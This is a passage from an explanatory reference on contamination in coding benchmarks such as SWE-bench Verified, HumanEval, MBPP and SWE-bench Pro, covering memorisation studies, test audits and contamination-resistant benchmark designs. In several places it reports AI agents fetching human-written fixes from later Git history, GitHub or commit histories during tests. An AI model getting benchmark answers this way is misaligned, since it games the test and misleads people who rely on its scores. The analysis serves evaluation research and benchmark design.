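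An average can also hide memorised patches. If an agent recited half of the reference patches exactly and wrote completely different code for the rest, its average similarity would be 0.5. Raghavendra and colleagues say that memorisation would appear as a cluster of patches with a similarity near 1, but they publish only the averages. They also give no figure for how similar two independent solutions would be. For restructuring tasks that figure may be quite high, since 64% of them specify the interface the new code must have. The low similarity on test-writing tasks is more reassuring, although programmers have so much freedom in writing tests that even an agent that knew the reference might write something different.

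A close match with the reference may also come from something the agent found while working. The *SWE Atlas* agents had internet access, and the researchers found four attempts to fetch content from GitHub, all in runs that failed. In SWE-bench, some agents could reach gold patches through later versions stored in a project's Git history, which Song deleted before testing. Unless researchers block this access or check the agents' logs, a close match does not show that the model had memorised the reference.

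## Whether memorisation inflates the scores

At least some models were trained on the benchmark tasks and can recall some of the answers, but this does not necessarily mean that their scores overstate their ability. A model may recall an answer that it could have worked out anyway, or it may fail to connect what it memorised with the question in the prompt.

Retraining models without the answers would have measured score inflation directly, but Riddell and colleagues could not afford to do this, so they compared groups of problems.

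### Problems with and without a match in the training data

About a fifth of the reference solutions in HumanEval and MBPP have a perfect match in StarCoderData, the code StarCoderBase was trained on. The largest StarCoderBase model solved 74 of the 104 MBPP problems with a match (71%), but 134 of the other 396 (34%). On HumanEval, it solved 20 of the 31 problems with a match (65%) and 30 of the other 133 (23%).

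These gaps are much larger than the score inflation they could imply. If exposure explained the whole gap on MBPP, the model would have scored 34% without it instead of 42%, an inflation of 8 percentage points. The inflation on HumanEval would also be 8 points.

The matched problems may also be easier, since very short solutions such as `return x + y` tend to have many matches. Riddell and colleagues therefore tested the same problems on CodeGen-NL, which was trained on different data. Its training set, the Pile, contains perfect matches for only 2 of the 104 MBPP problems. If those problems were easy in general, CodeGen-NL should do well on them too.

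| Benchmark and model | Match in StarCoderData | No match in StarCoderData | Match in the Pile | No match in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, StarCoderBase-15.5B | 71.2% | 33.8% | 55.6% | 41.1% |
| MBPP, CodeGen-NL-16B | 11.5% | 21.7% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| HumanEval, StarCoderBase-15.5B | 64.5% | 22.6% | 80.0% | 23.6% |
| HumanEval, CodeGen-NL-16B | 48.4% | 6.8% | 60.0% | 8.3% |

On MBPP, CodeGen-NL did worse on the problems with a match in StarCoderData than on the rest, so those problems are not easier for every model. StarCoderBase's advantage must come largely from its training, but that could include legitimate learning. StarCoderData probably contains far more Python than the Pile's code section, and a model trained on many similar exercises will do better on these problems even if its training data didn't include their solutions.

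The same check does not work on HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 problems with a match in the Pile also have one in StarCoderData. The published counts still allow a rough comparison. CodeGen-NL solved 15 of the 31 problems with a match in StarCoderData. At most 12 of these can also have a match in the Pile, since it solved only 12 such problems. It therefore solved at least 3 of the 15 problems that only StarCoderData matches (20%), compared with at most 9 of the 129 that neither matches (7%). This suggests that the matched HumanEval problems are easier, though three successes are weak evidence. Riddell and colleagues conclude that the link between exposure and success is independent of difficulty, which their data support for MBPP but not for HumanEval.

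Near matches do not show a consistent benefit either. On HumanEval, StarCoderBase solved 15 of the 34 problems whose best match scored above 90 but below 100, 3 of the 39 whose best match scored above 80 and up to 90, and 12 of the 60 whose best match scored 80 or below. If similar code in the training data steadily raised the chance of success, the model should not have done worst on the middle group.

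Riddell and colleagues also suggest that exposure accounts for much of the difference between models. After they removed every MBPP problem with a match above 80, StarCoderBase's lead over Pythia-12B shrank from 23.8 to 13.9 points. But they removed 254 problems for StarCoderBase and 57 for Pythia, so the two models were scored on different sets of problems. A fair comparison would remove the same problems for both.

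### Experiments with controlled exposure

Fine-tuning experiments show that training on benchmark problems can inflate scores greatly. Training on rewritten HumanEval problems more than doubled CodeLlama's score, and training on exact copies of half of MBPP raised Olmo 3's accuracy on that half by 17 points. In both cases, though, this training took place shortly before the test. For most models, the benchmark is a tiny part of a huge training set, and further training follows.

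Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tried to imitate this more ordinary kind of exposure. They distinguished four cases, which for a task that asks for a function from a description are:

- **Input only:** the training data contains the description but not the function.
- **Output only:** it contains the function but not the description.
- **Unpaired:** it contains both, but in separate places.
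- **Paired:** it contains both together.

The researchers trained two small models from scratch, RoBERTa with 125 million parameters and GPT-2 with 150 million, on about 160,000 Java functions or 250,000 Python functions. For each kind of exposure, they added the relevant parts of the test examples to the training data and removed the same number of random functions to keep the amount of data constant. They then fine-tuned every model on up to 100,000 examples of its task, which was writing code from descriptions, translating code between languages or summarising code, and compared it with a model that had never seen the test material.

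None of the four kinds of exposure raised the small models' scores significantly. However, paired exposure helped GPT-2 when the researchers tested it without fine-tuning. Its code generation scores were 14% to 85% higher than the control's on CrystalBLEU, a version of BLEU that ignores very common word sequences. Extensive fine-tuning removed this advantage. Bordt and colleagues similarly found that models can lose the benefit of seeing test questions if they train on enough other text afterwards.

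Retraining large models was too expensive, so Yang, Lin and colleagues tested the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA and StarCoder on text already in the models' published training data. For each comparison, they took 100 examples and made control versions by renaming functions and variables, for instance from `fieldName` to `fieldIdentifier`. Scores rose only when the models had seen inputs paired with their outputs. On code generation, the models then scored 6% to 22% higher on the original examples than on the renamed ones.

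The 22% rise is small in absolute terms. StarCoder's CrystalBLEU score on Python went from 4.72 to 5.75, on a scale that goes up to 100. The researchers also measured only similarity to the reference and did not run the programs. If a model replaces its own correct solution with a memorised one, its similarity score rises but its pass rate stays the same. One recalled line may also turn a failing program into a passing one while barely changing the text.

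Unfamiliar names alone probably do not explain the gains from paired exposure, although renaming could lower scores by itself because unusual names are harder to predict. The researchers applied the same kind of renaming in the output-only comparison, and the exposed versions did not score higher there. StarCoder did slightly better on the renamed Java functions (50.81) than on the originals (47.83).

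The published p-values support the claim that the other kinds of exposure did not raise scores, but not the broader claim that they made no difference. In one unpaired comparison, LLaMA scored 24.80 on the exposed code and 26.54 on the renamed code. Repeated runs varied by less than 0.1, so a two-sided test, which the researchers say they used, would have found this difference significant. Yet the paper gives a p-value of 1.000, and its published values fit a one-sided test for increases.

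HumanEval puts each description directly above its solution, and MBPP also stores the two together, so a complete copy of either benchmark is paired exposure. GitHub keeps an issue and its fix on separate pages, which is closer to unpaired exposure, but SWE-bench put both into one record. If the results carry over to SWE-bench, copies of that record could inflate scores more than the original pages did. However, Yang, Lin and colleagues tested unpaired exposure in large models only on translation between programming languages. Many pull requests also describe the problem they solve, so a project's history already contains some paired material.

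### Scores without the suspected tasks

Companies can check their own models for signs of memorisation and recalculate the scores without the flagged problems. In its April 2026 release notes for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic states that its screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, and that the model's margin over Claude Opus 4.6 held when it excluded all of these problems.

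This is useful evidence about how the two models compare, but weak evidence about either model's score. If both models have memorised the same answers, removing those tasks can lower both scores without changing the margin between them. The release notes do not give the number of flagged tasks or the scores without them.

Removing tasks that models may have memorised could lower two models' scores but widen the gap between them. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent company that tests models, Opus 4.7 passed 410 of the 500 tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 391. Suppose a screen for memorisation flagged 100 tasks that both models had passed. On the remaining 400, Opus 4.7's score would fall from 82.0% to 77.5% and Opus 4.6's from 78.2% to 72.8%, so the newer model's lead would grow from 3.8 to 4.8 points.

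Anthropic disclosed more about its screening of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If any model appeared to have memorised a task, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. It repeated the comparison with stricter and looser thresholds. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the analysis, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead over the other models at every threshold.

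A range of thresholds is better than a single cut-off, but a screen of this kind can still miss memorised information that leaves no trace in the text, such as which file the developers changed. It can also remove legitimate successes, particularly on tasks with one obvious short repair. Because these tasks are easier than average, removing them would lower the scores even without any inflation, so a lower score after screening is not a direct measure of inflation.

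Rewriting the questions avoids some of these problems. Anthropic found most of the question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv Reasoning, a test about scientific charts, in its training data. It wrote 100 altered versions of the questions, and all the models it tested scored slightly higher on these than on the originals. The altered questions may have been a little easier, but the result shows that extensive exposure to a test does not always visibly inflate scores.

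Anthropic also tried to measure how much Mythos Preview remembered of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. Without web access or room to reason, the model answered 24% of the questions correctly. Some of its replies contained long deductions, and counting only the short replies lowered the figure to 15.1%, which the company considers a better upper limit on memorisation. With search tools, the model scored 86.9%. If the model could have found 85% of the memorised answers by searching, memorisation would have added only about 2 points to that score.

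Experiments on HumanEval+ suggest inflation more indirectly. *Beyond Passing Tests* applied ten techniques for improving code quality to several models. Almost every technique lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that were initially most accurate. One technique, which feeds the problems a code checker finds back to the model, lowered the score by up to 9.94 points. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training cutoffs, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

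The techniques may have pushed the models away from correct solutions that they had memorised. But a model that already solves nearly all of HumanEval+ has little room to improve, so unnecessary changes to good programs could produce the same pattern. The review mentions both contamination and the high starting scores, but its results do not distinguish between these explanations.

### Tests that require more than the issue describes

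Scores on SWE-bench Verified also depend on the quality of its tests. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these tasks, the tests are too narrow and require implementation details that a correct repair does not need. In another 26, they are too wide and check for behaviour that the issue does not mention. The remaining 7 have other faults. The sample was deliberately weighted towards tasks that were hard for o3, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks may also contain faults, but probably fewer of the kind that make correct repairs fail.

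The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. In the issue, a user wants pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, to show that `a` is a string when a program contains `a: str = None`. Developers could add this in many ways, but the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`. If a patch gives that function another name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any of the tests in the file, so even a correct patch fails. The SWE-bench researchers tried to filter out tasks with this type of error but missed this one.

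The tests for sympy-18199 cover more than the issue described in the task. That issue concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations involving remainders. The call `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` looks for numbers whose fifth power leaves the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. Since 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0, so 0 is a solution, but the function doesn't return it. The human pull request also fixed two other issues, which the tests cover but SWE-bench's description leaves out. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described error correctly and then failed the tests for the other issues.

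Faults like these favour models that remember the repair, but they can do so without inflating those models' scores. Suppose two models can both make pyreverse read type hints, and only one remembers the required name. That model passes because of contamination, yet its pass correctly reflects its ability to do the repair. The other model's failure understates its ability, so the comparison between them is unfair.

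### Answers available during the test

A model can also find an answer in the material it receives for the task, without having memorised it. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined 251 patches from SWE-agent with GPT-4 that had passed all the SWE-bench tests. For 82 (32.67%), the issue or its comments contained the solution. Another 78 (31.08%) had passed even though they were wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the human repair.

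One weak test involves Django's `OrderedSet`, a collection that keeps its elements in order. The issue is a request for a way to loop through the collection backwards. According to Aleithan and colleagues, the model's patch behaves differently from the human one, yet both pass. Weak tests like this raise scores without any recall, as they did in HumanEval.

Sources disagree about whether models see the comments on an issue. Aleithan and colleagues write that models receive the comments, under the name `hints_text`, along with the issue. OpenAI says that in the standard test a model receives only the original issue text and the project's code. If so, a solution that appears only in a comment doesn't help the model. The 32.67% combines solutions from issues and comments, so it is an upper limit for the standard test. Some issues do contain the answer, as the Django username task shows. Aleithan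 and colleagues also print a SymPy issue that includes the exact code needed for the repair.

*SWE-Bench+* reports that removing the suspicious patches cuts the score from 12.47% to 3.97%, although a later passage gives 5.49%. The 3.97% matches the 91 patches that the researchers considered sound, out of 2,294 tasks. But the 12.47% counts 286 patches, including 35 that the researchers had already dropped because they could not confirm from the logs that all tests had passed. The 251 patches they examined correspond to a score of 10.9%, which is a fairer starting point.

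Counting every task with a published solution as a failure also exaggerates the effect. If a third of all SWE-bench issues contain solutions, that third should be removed from the total as well as from the successes. The score on the remaining tasks would still be about 10.9%. It would fall only if the model had passed tasks with a solution more often than the others. This seems likely, but the researchers checked only the successful patches, so their data do not show how large the difference is.

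They also built new tasks from issues posted between November 2023 and August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested, and left out issues that contained solutions. AutoCodeRover, a coding agent that used GPT-4o, scored 3.83% on these, compared with 18.83% on SWE-bench. SWE-agent with GPT-4 fell to 0.55%. The drops are consistent with memorisation, but besides being newer, the tasks come from issues without solutions and may also be harder. GPT-3.5 with a simple search tool improved from 0.17% to 0.55%, though scores this low depend on only a few tasks.

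The testing software affects scores as well. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% with a simple agent that can only type commands, but 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex agent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the agent software, the environments and the limits on how much text a model can process. The upgrade significantly raised the scores, even though the models had not changed. A higher score from a different setup could therefore be mistaken for a gain from memorisation when only the software has improved.

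### Scores above the apparent ceiling

OpenAI's audit seems to imply a limit on how high a model can score on SWE-bench Verified without already knowing the answers. OpenAI did not calculate this limit, so the calculation here is this reference's own. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If they were impossible to pass without knowing the answers, an uncontaminated model could score at most 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

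When OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, the best reported score was 80.9%, just below that ceiling. Sixteen models on the Vals AI leaderboard had exceeded the ceiling by 1 September 2026. Claude Opus 5 was first with 97%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro with 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 96.2%. Vals AI now considers the benchmark saturated and no longer tests new models on it.

A score of 97% means that Claude Opus 5 passed 485 tasks and failed 15. Even if all 15 failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed at least 67 of them. It also passed at least 34 of the 49 tasks whose tests are too narrow. Four explanations are possible, and more than one may apply.

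**The audit may have been too strict.** OpenAI describes the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so models may still solve some of them. A reviewer can reasonably call a test unfair if it rejects one valid repair, even if it accepts the repair that most programmers would write. OpenAI also selected tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, which may include some that it solved occasionally. The 83.6% is therefore not a strict ceiling. But some of the faults are severe, and the audit is unlikely to have been wrong about most of the 82 tasks.

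**The models may have inferred what the tests require.** The name `get_annotation`, for example, fits pylint's style, so a model could choose it without having seen the repair. Where tests are too wide, a thorough model might fix related problems in the same function. Inferring such requirements is a programming skill, although SWE-bench does not set out to measure it. Inference is a less convincing explanation for arbitrary details, and a model would need to guess right in at least 34 of the 49 narrow tasks.

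The models may have memorised the fixes. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in at least one of them it recalled a parameter from Django's later history. Newer models have had more opportunities to learn such details. A model trained on web pages from after February 2026 could also have learned them from OpenAI's audit article, which names `get_annotation` and explains what the SymPy tests check.

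**The models may have found the answers during the test.** Earlier agents could sometimes find the human-written fix in later versions of the code in a project's Git history. Vals AI runs each task in an isolated environment and gives the model only a command line, but its published method does not specify whether it removes later versions or blocks internet access. A model could get the exact name that a test requires from either the later versions or the internet.

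Other results on the leaderboard do not show whether memorisation inflates the scores. GPT-5.2 passed 89% of the tasks that should take less than 15 minutes but only 38% of those that should take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 97% of the short tasks and all 42 of the long ones. A model could score about equally well on easy and hard tasks because it remembered the repairs or because it was good enough to solve nearly all of them.

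Claude Opus 5 averaged more than nine minutes and about a million tokens per task. That doesn't look like simple recitation, which took Opus 4.6 about five seconds on the two Django tasks in Song's experiment. But a model can remember a single function name and still spend several minutes reading the project and testing its repair.

I think recall probably accounts for some of the 67 or more successes, because inference and an over-strict audit seem unlikely to explain all of them. The leaderboard gives only totals, which aren't enough to estimate how many successes came from recall. If recall explained all 67, it would have added 13.4 points to the score, though some of those points would only offset unfair failures, as in the pylint example. Recall may also have helped on some of the 418 other tasks, which this calculation leaves out.

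Researchers could narrow down the explanations by testing a model on repairs made after its training cutoff, choosing repairs whose tests require equally specific names that the issue does not mention. If the model passed 70% of these without access to the answers, inference could explain most of its success on the narrow tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If it passed only 10%, recall or access to the answers during the test would be a much better explanation.

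## Building benchmarks that resist memorisation

Several newer benchmarks guard against memorisation by testing each model only on tasks that appeared after its training cutoff. Other benchmark makers rewrite old tasks, choose code that model developers are unlikely or unable to train on, or try to keep their files out of training data. None of these defences prevents every kind of exposure, and most make a benchmark smaller, more expensive or harder to check.

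### Contest problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. Evaluators test a model on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer does not disclose a cutoff. The model has therefore not trained on the original solutions or on any copies that appeared because of the benchmark. The 2024 paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each.

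The dates can also reveal contamination. A 33-billion-parameter base model from DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, the month the model was released. Mistral's coding model Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems from before February 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so a single problem can move a monthly score by more than 5 points, but that cannot explain a fall from 60% to nearly zero.

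LeetCode's problems also did not suddenly become much harder, since the scores of GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff of April 2023 made every problem new to it, did not change drastically over the period. On AtCoder, each model scored about as well on new problems as on old ones, perhaps because fewer AtCoder solutions were in the training data. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues summarise the results as a drop of 15–20% on problems from after a model's cutoff. This is too general, because some models' scores dropped sharply, mainly on LeetCode, while others' hardly dropped at all.

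Some models that do well on HumanEval+ do much worse on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek's smallest instruction-trained model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Base models and closed commercial models tended to do about equally well on both, while many fine-tuned open models did well only on HumanEval+. The leakage through synthetic exercises described earlier could explain this, but so could exercises that merely resembled HumanEval in style. Jain and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data may lack variety.

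The main drawback of scoring by date is a smaller test. Jain and colleagues used only the 349 problems from September 2023 onwards so that they could compare the DeepSeek models fairly. They repeatedly drew 349 problems from their full set of 511 and estimate that the choice of problems changes scores by 1 to 1.5 points. These sets share most of their problems, so the estimate probably understates the uncertainty. If the 349 are instead treated as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar problems, the standard error for a model that solves 40% of them could be as high as 2.6 points.

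A model with a later cutoff has even fewer usable problems, and eventually none if nobody adds more. *USA*, a September 2026 paper on training language agents, used version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which has 1,055 problems but ends in April 2025. None of those problems is new to a model with a 2026 cutoff. Contests continue, and *Beyond Passing Tests* found some in a related benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, that were held after the cutoffs of all its models. Readers of a LiveCodeBench score therefore need to know which dates it covers.

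### Fresh bug reports

The SWE-bench paper suggested rerunning its pipeline on newer issues, but people had to set up the software for each project by hand. Two groups have since automated this step.

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, narrowed about 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks from 3,468 Python projects. A language model reads each project's documentation and writes installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The team's leaderboard uses 294 of the tasks. The team runs every model five times with the same simple agent and flags a result if any of the issues are older than the model's release.

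In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), Zhang, He and colleagues describe SWE-bench-Live, which began with 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all based on issues from January 2024 to April 2025. They planned to add tasks every month. An agent sets up each project using a modified installer that offers only software versions that existed at the time of the issue.

Models score much lower on these fresh tasks than on SWE-bench Verified:

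| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Fresh tasks | Source of fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.2% | 19.3% | SWE-bench-Live |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.7% | 21.3% | SWE-rebench |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | SWE-rebench |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | SWE-rebench |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | SWE-rebench |

Each model used the same agent on both benchmarks, so the agent does not explain the gaps. But the fresh tasks are probably harder. The average repair in SWE-bench-Live changes about 103 lines in three files, although the median is 24 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 48% of tasks that require changing fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those that involve three or more files.

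Faulty tasks probably lower the scores too. Three people checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-rebench relies on a language model trained on their ratings. The model was 79% accurate at judging whether an issue was clear, but 329 of the 413 test examples (80%) had the same rating, so always giving that rating would have done just as well. It was 67% accurate at judging whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common rating.

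Comparing two models on both benchmarks avoids some of these problems, because each benchmark is equally hard for both models. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 beat the December version by 4.5 points on SWE-bench Verified but was 0.6 points behind on the fresh tasks. We would expect this if the newer version had gained from exposure to SWE-bench Verified. However, the published percentages imply only about 105 fresh tasks, which is too few to be confident.

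Other results from SWE-bench-Live are evidence against a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included repairs from early 2024 but hardly any from 2025. Yet its success rate stayed fairly level across the five quarters. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer issues are not harder, but the result also suggests that exposure to the older repairs did not help much. The projects in SWE-bench-Live are mostly less famous than Django, so their repairs probably have fewer copies online.

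Zhang and colleagues also found that the model resolved 23.0% of the tasks from old SWE-bench projects and 18.9% of the others, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the old projects. Only 216 tasks came from the old projects, so the gap could be chance. Even on those familiar projects, the model did only about half as well as on SWE-bench Verified.

### What a recent date does not rule out

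A model may have already seen the solution to a newly written task. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues report a warning from a research workshop that live benchmarks still leak because programmers often copy code between projects. If a project fixes a bug in 2026 by adopting a function that another library has had since 2020, the model may have seen that function in training. The only figure they give, that about 65% of Python packages link to a repository, does not measure how often repairs are copied. Contest problems have the same weakness, since Spiesberger and colleagues found equivalents of most of the Codeforces problems they checked.

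New tasks also stop being a test on unseen problems once models have trained on them. Badertdinov and colleagues published their 21,336 tasks partly so that developers could train agents on them. Their leaderboard therefore needs a continuous supply of new tasks, and scores from different months come from different sets of tasks.

### Rewritten HumanEval problems

Another defence is to change a familiar problem so that a memorised answer no longer solves it. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, 828 problems that GPT-4 derived from HumanEval. GPT-4 also wrote solutions and tests, and it revised a problem's description if two of its solutions gave different outputs. The researchers checked every final problem by hand.

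EvoEval has seven parts. Two of them reword the descriptions of all 164 problems, one at greater length and one more briefly, without changing the task. A model that has memorised the original answer can still pass these if it recognises the problem. The other five parts have 100 problems each and require new answers:

- **Difficult** adds requirements.
- **Creative** turns the problem into an unusual story.
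- **Subtle** changes one detail.
- **Combine** merges two problems.
- **Tool use** supplies helper functions for a larger problem.

For example, one HumanEval problem is to count the vowels in a string. In the subtle version, only lowercase vowels count, so a model that reproduces the original solution will fail because that solution also counts capitals.

Across 51 models, scores on the rewritten problems were 39.4% lower on average than on HumanEval, with drops ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%. GPT-4 and two other leading models solved almost 85% of HumanEval but only about half of the difficult problems. Xia and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to HumanEval. But most of the rewrites are harder by design, and a model that had never seen HumanEval would also do worse on problems with more requirements, so the average drop is weak evidence of memorisation.

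The subtle problems are a better test because they are about as long as the originals and usually about as difficult. Xia and colleagues found that instruction-trained models were more sensitive to subtle changes and rewording than the base models they came from. The instruction-trained models may be recalling the familiar version, or they may be reading instructions less carefully. To show recall, one would need to check whether the failed programs solve the original problem instead.

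Rewriting problems takes little effort, and a benchmark maker can repeat it as often as necessary. But EvoEval is public, so later models may have trained on its problems too.

### Disguised repositories

A benchmark can also rewrite a task at test time, so that there is no fixed version to memorise. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* does this for SWE-bench Verified by rewording the issue, renaming the project's files, classes and functions, reordering definitions within files, and rewriting code near the repair without changing its behaviour. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. The researchers ran the projects' tests on the reordered and rewritten code to make sure the bug remained and everything else still worked.

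| Model | Original tasks | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

The names made the largest difference. Rewording the issue did not change two models' scores and lowered the third's by 2 points. Gemini's larger drop may reflect the choice of tasks, since it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

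In one Django task, an agent working on the original code searched for a method name from the issue and found the right file almost at once. After the names were changed, it produced the same patch but needed 217 actions instead of 37. Testing this way is also more expensive, because the models read 2.4 to 3.6 times as much text as they do with the original code.

New names could make a project harder to understand even for someone who has never seen it. `QuerySet` suggests a set of database results, while `LedgerSuite` suggests something to do with accounting. To check this, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks from after the model's release, and it scored 17.27% both with and without the changes. They conclude that the changes do not make tasks harder.

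That control is weaker than it looks, because 17.27% is only 19 tasks. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. Losing the same share of the newer tasks it solved would mean losing four or five, which could easily go unnoticed. The number of actions is better evidence. It rose by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the newer tasks, so the familiar names evidently helped the model much more on the older tasks.

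This help need not come from remembering the repairs. A programmer who knows Django well would also lose time if all its names changed, and using that knowledge is legitimate. Testing on new Django issues, with and without the disguise, would show how much of the drop comes from knowing the project.

### Restricted code: SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI tried to avoid contamination by choosing code that developers have legal or practical reasons not to train on. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks in three sets:

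| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone can download the tasks |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private projects from start-ups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

All of the open-source projects have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this deters companies from training commercial models on the code. Companies can still download it, however, and the paper did not test whether they leave it out of their training data. SWE-bench already includes one GPL project, pylint, so comparing recall on pylint tasks with recall on the others would be a first step towards testing this. The commercial code is much better protected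 because it was never public, but Scale AI had to buy it.

SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 repairs change only one or two lines. The average SWE-bench Pro repair changes 107 lines in four files. To make the tests fair, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect. One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue, and its description specifies that a function must be called `stage_from_google_books`. Without the name in the description, a model that remembered it would have had an unfair advantage, as in the pylint task described earlier.

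OpenAI found that recall was rarer on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, but still occurred. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites the April 2026 launch announcement for GPT-5.5, which says that AI companies have seen evidence of memorisation on the public set. Models could also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests models, dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

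### Why the drop from Verified to Pro does not measure contamination

When SWE-bench Pro came out, the best models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified and about 23% on the new benchmark. Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues write that this 47-point decline "strongly indicates memorization rather than genuine repair capability". But the benchmarks differ in much more than whether models may have seen them in training. SWE-bench Pro has longer repairs and includes projects in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

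The 23% also depends on the test conditions. OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has four quite different scores in the same paper:

| Conditions | Score |
|---|---|
| Public set, $2 limit per task | 25.9% |
| Public set, $2 limit, without the added requirements and names | 8.4% |
| Public set, main results, no stated cost limit | 41.8% |
| Commercial set | 15.7% |

The score in the third row is 16 points higher than in the first, a difference equal to a third of the supposed memorisation effect, even though the model's training data did not change. The commercial score may be low because the code is private or because the tasks are harder, and the paper does not make clear whether the cost limit applied.

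The held-out set could help separate these explanations because Scale AI designed it to mirror the public one. If a new model's lead over an older one were much larger on the public tasks than on the held-out tasks, exposure would be a likely reason. The 2025 paper reports no held-out scores.

OpenAI reports that scores on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at its medium setting with the $2 limit. The best score in the paper's main results is 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would make the increase 37 points instead of 57. Models became more capable during those months, but the public tasks were also available for training.

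### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, five months after recommending SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark's public set. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

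The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter. Some tests are too strict, others check too little and let incomplete repairs pass, and some prompts are misleading or leave out requirements. Scale AI's reviewers had checked the tests and written out the requirements to prevent such faults.

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, yet the best score was 80.3%. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which makes them easier. The engineers identified this as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark. If only the other 180 of their 249 broken tasks are impossible, a model could solve up to 551 tasks, or 75.4%. The agents' figures give a maximum of 76.7%.

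The best model scored 80.3%, or 587 passes, so it passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that the reviewers considered unfair or misleading. The possible explanations are the same as for the scores above the apparent ceiling on SWE-bench Verified.

### Canary strings, passwords and held-back answers

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended that benchmark makers password-protect the files they publish and be strict about including canary strings, unique markers that let developers find benchmark files and exclude them from training data.

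| Precaution | What it prevents | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Accidental training on marked files | Developers filter for the marker, and people who copy tasks keep it |
| Password-protected file | Automatic collection by web crawlers | Users do not repost the unpacked tasks |
| Held-back answers | Training on tasks together with official solutions | Someone runs a marking service, and users do not publish working solutions |

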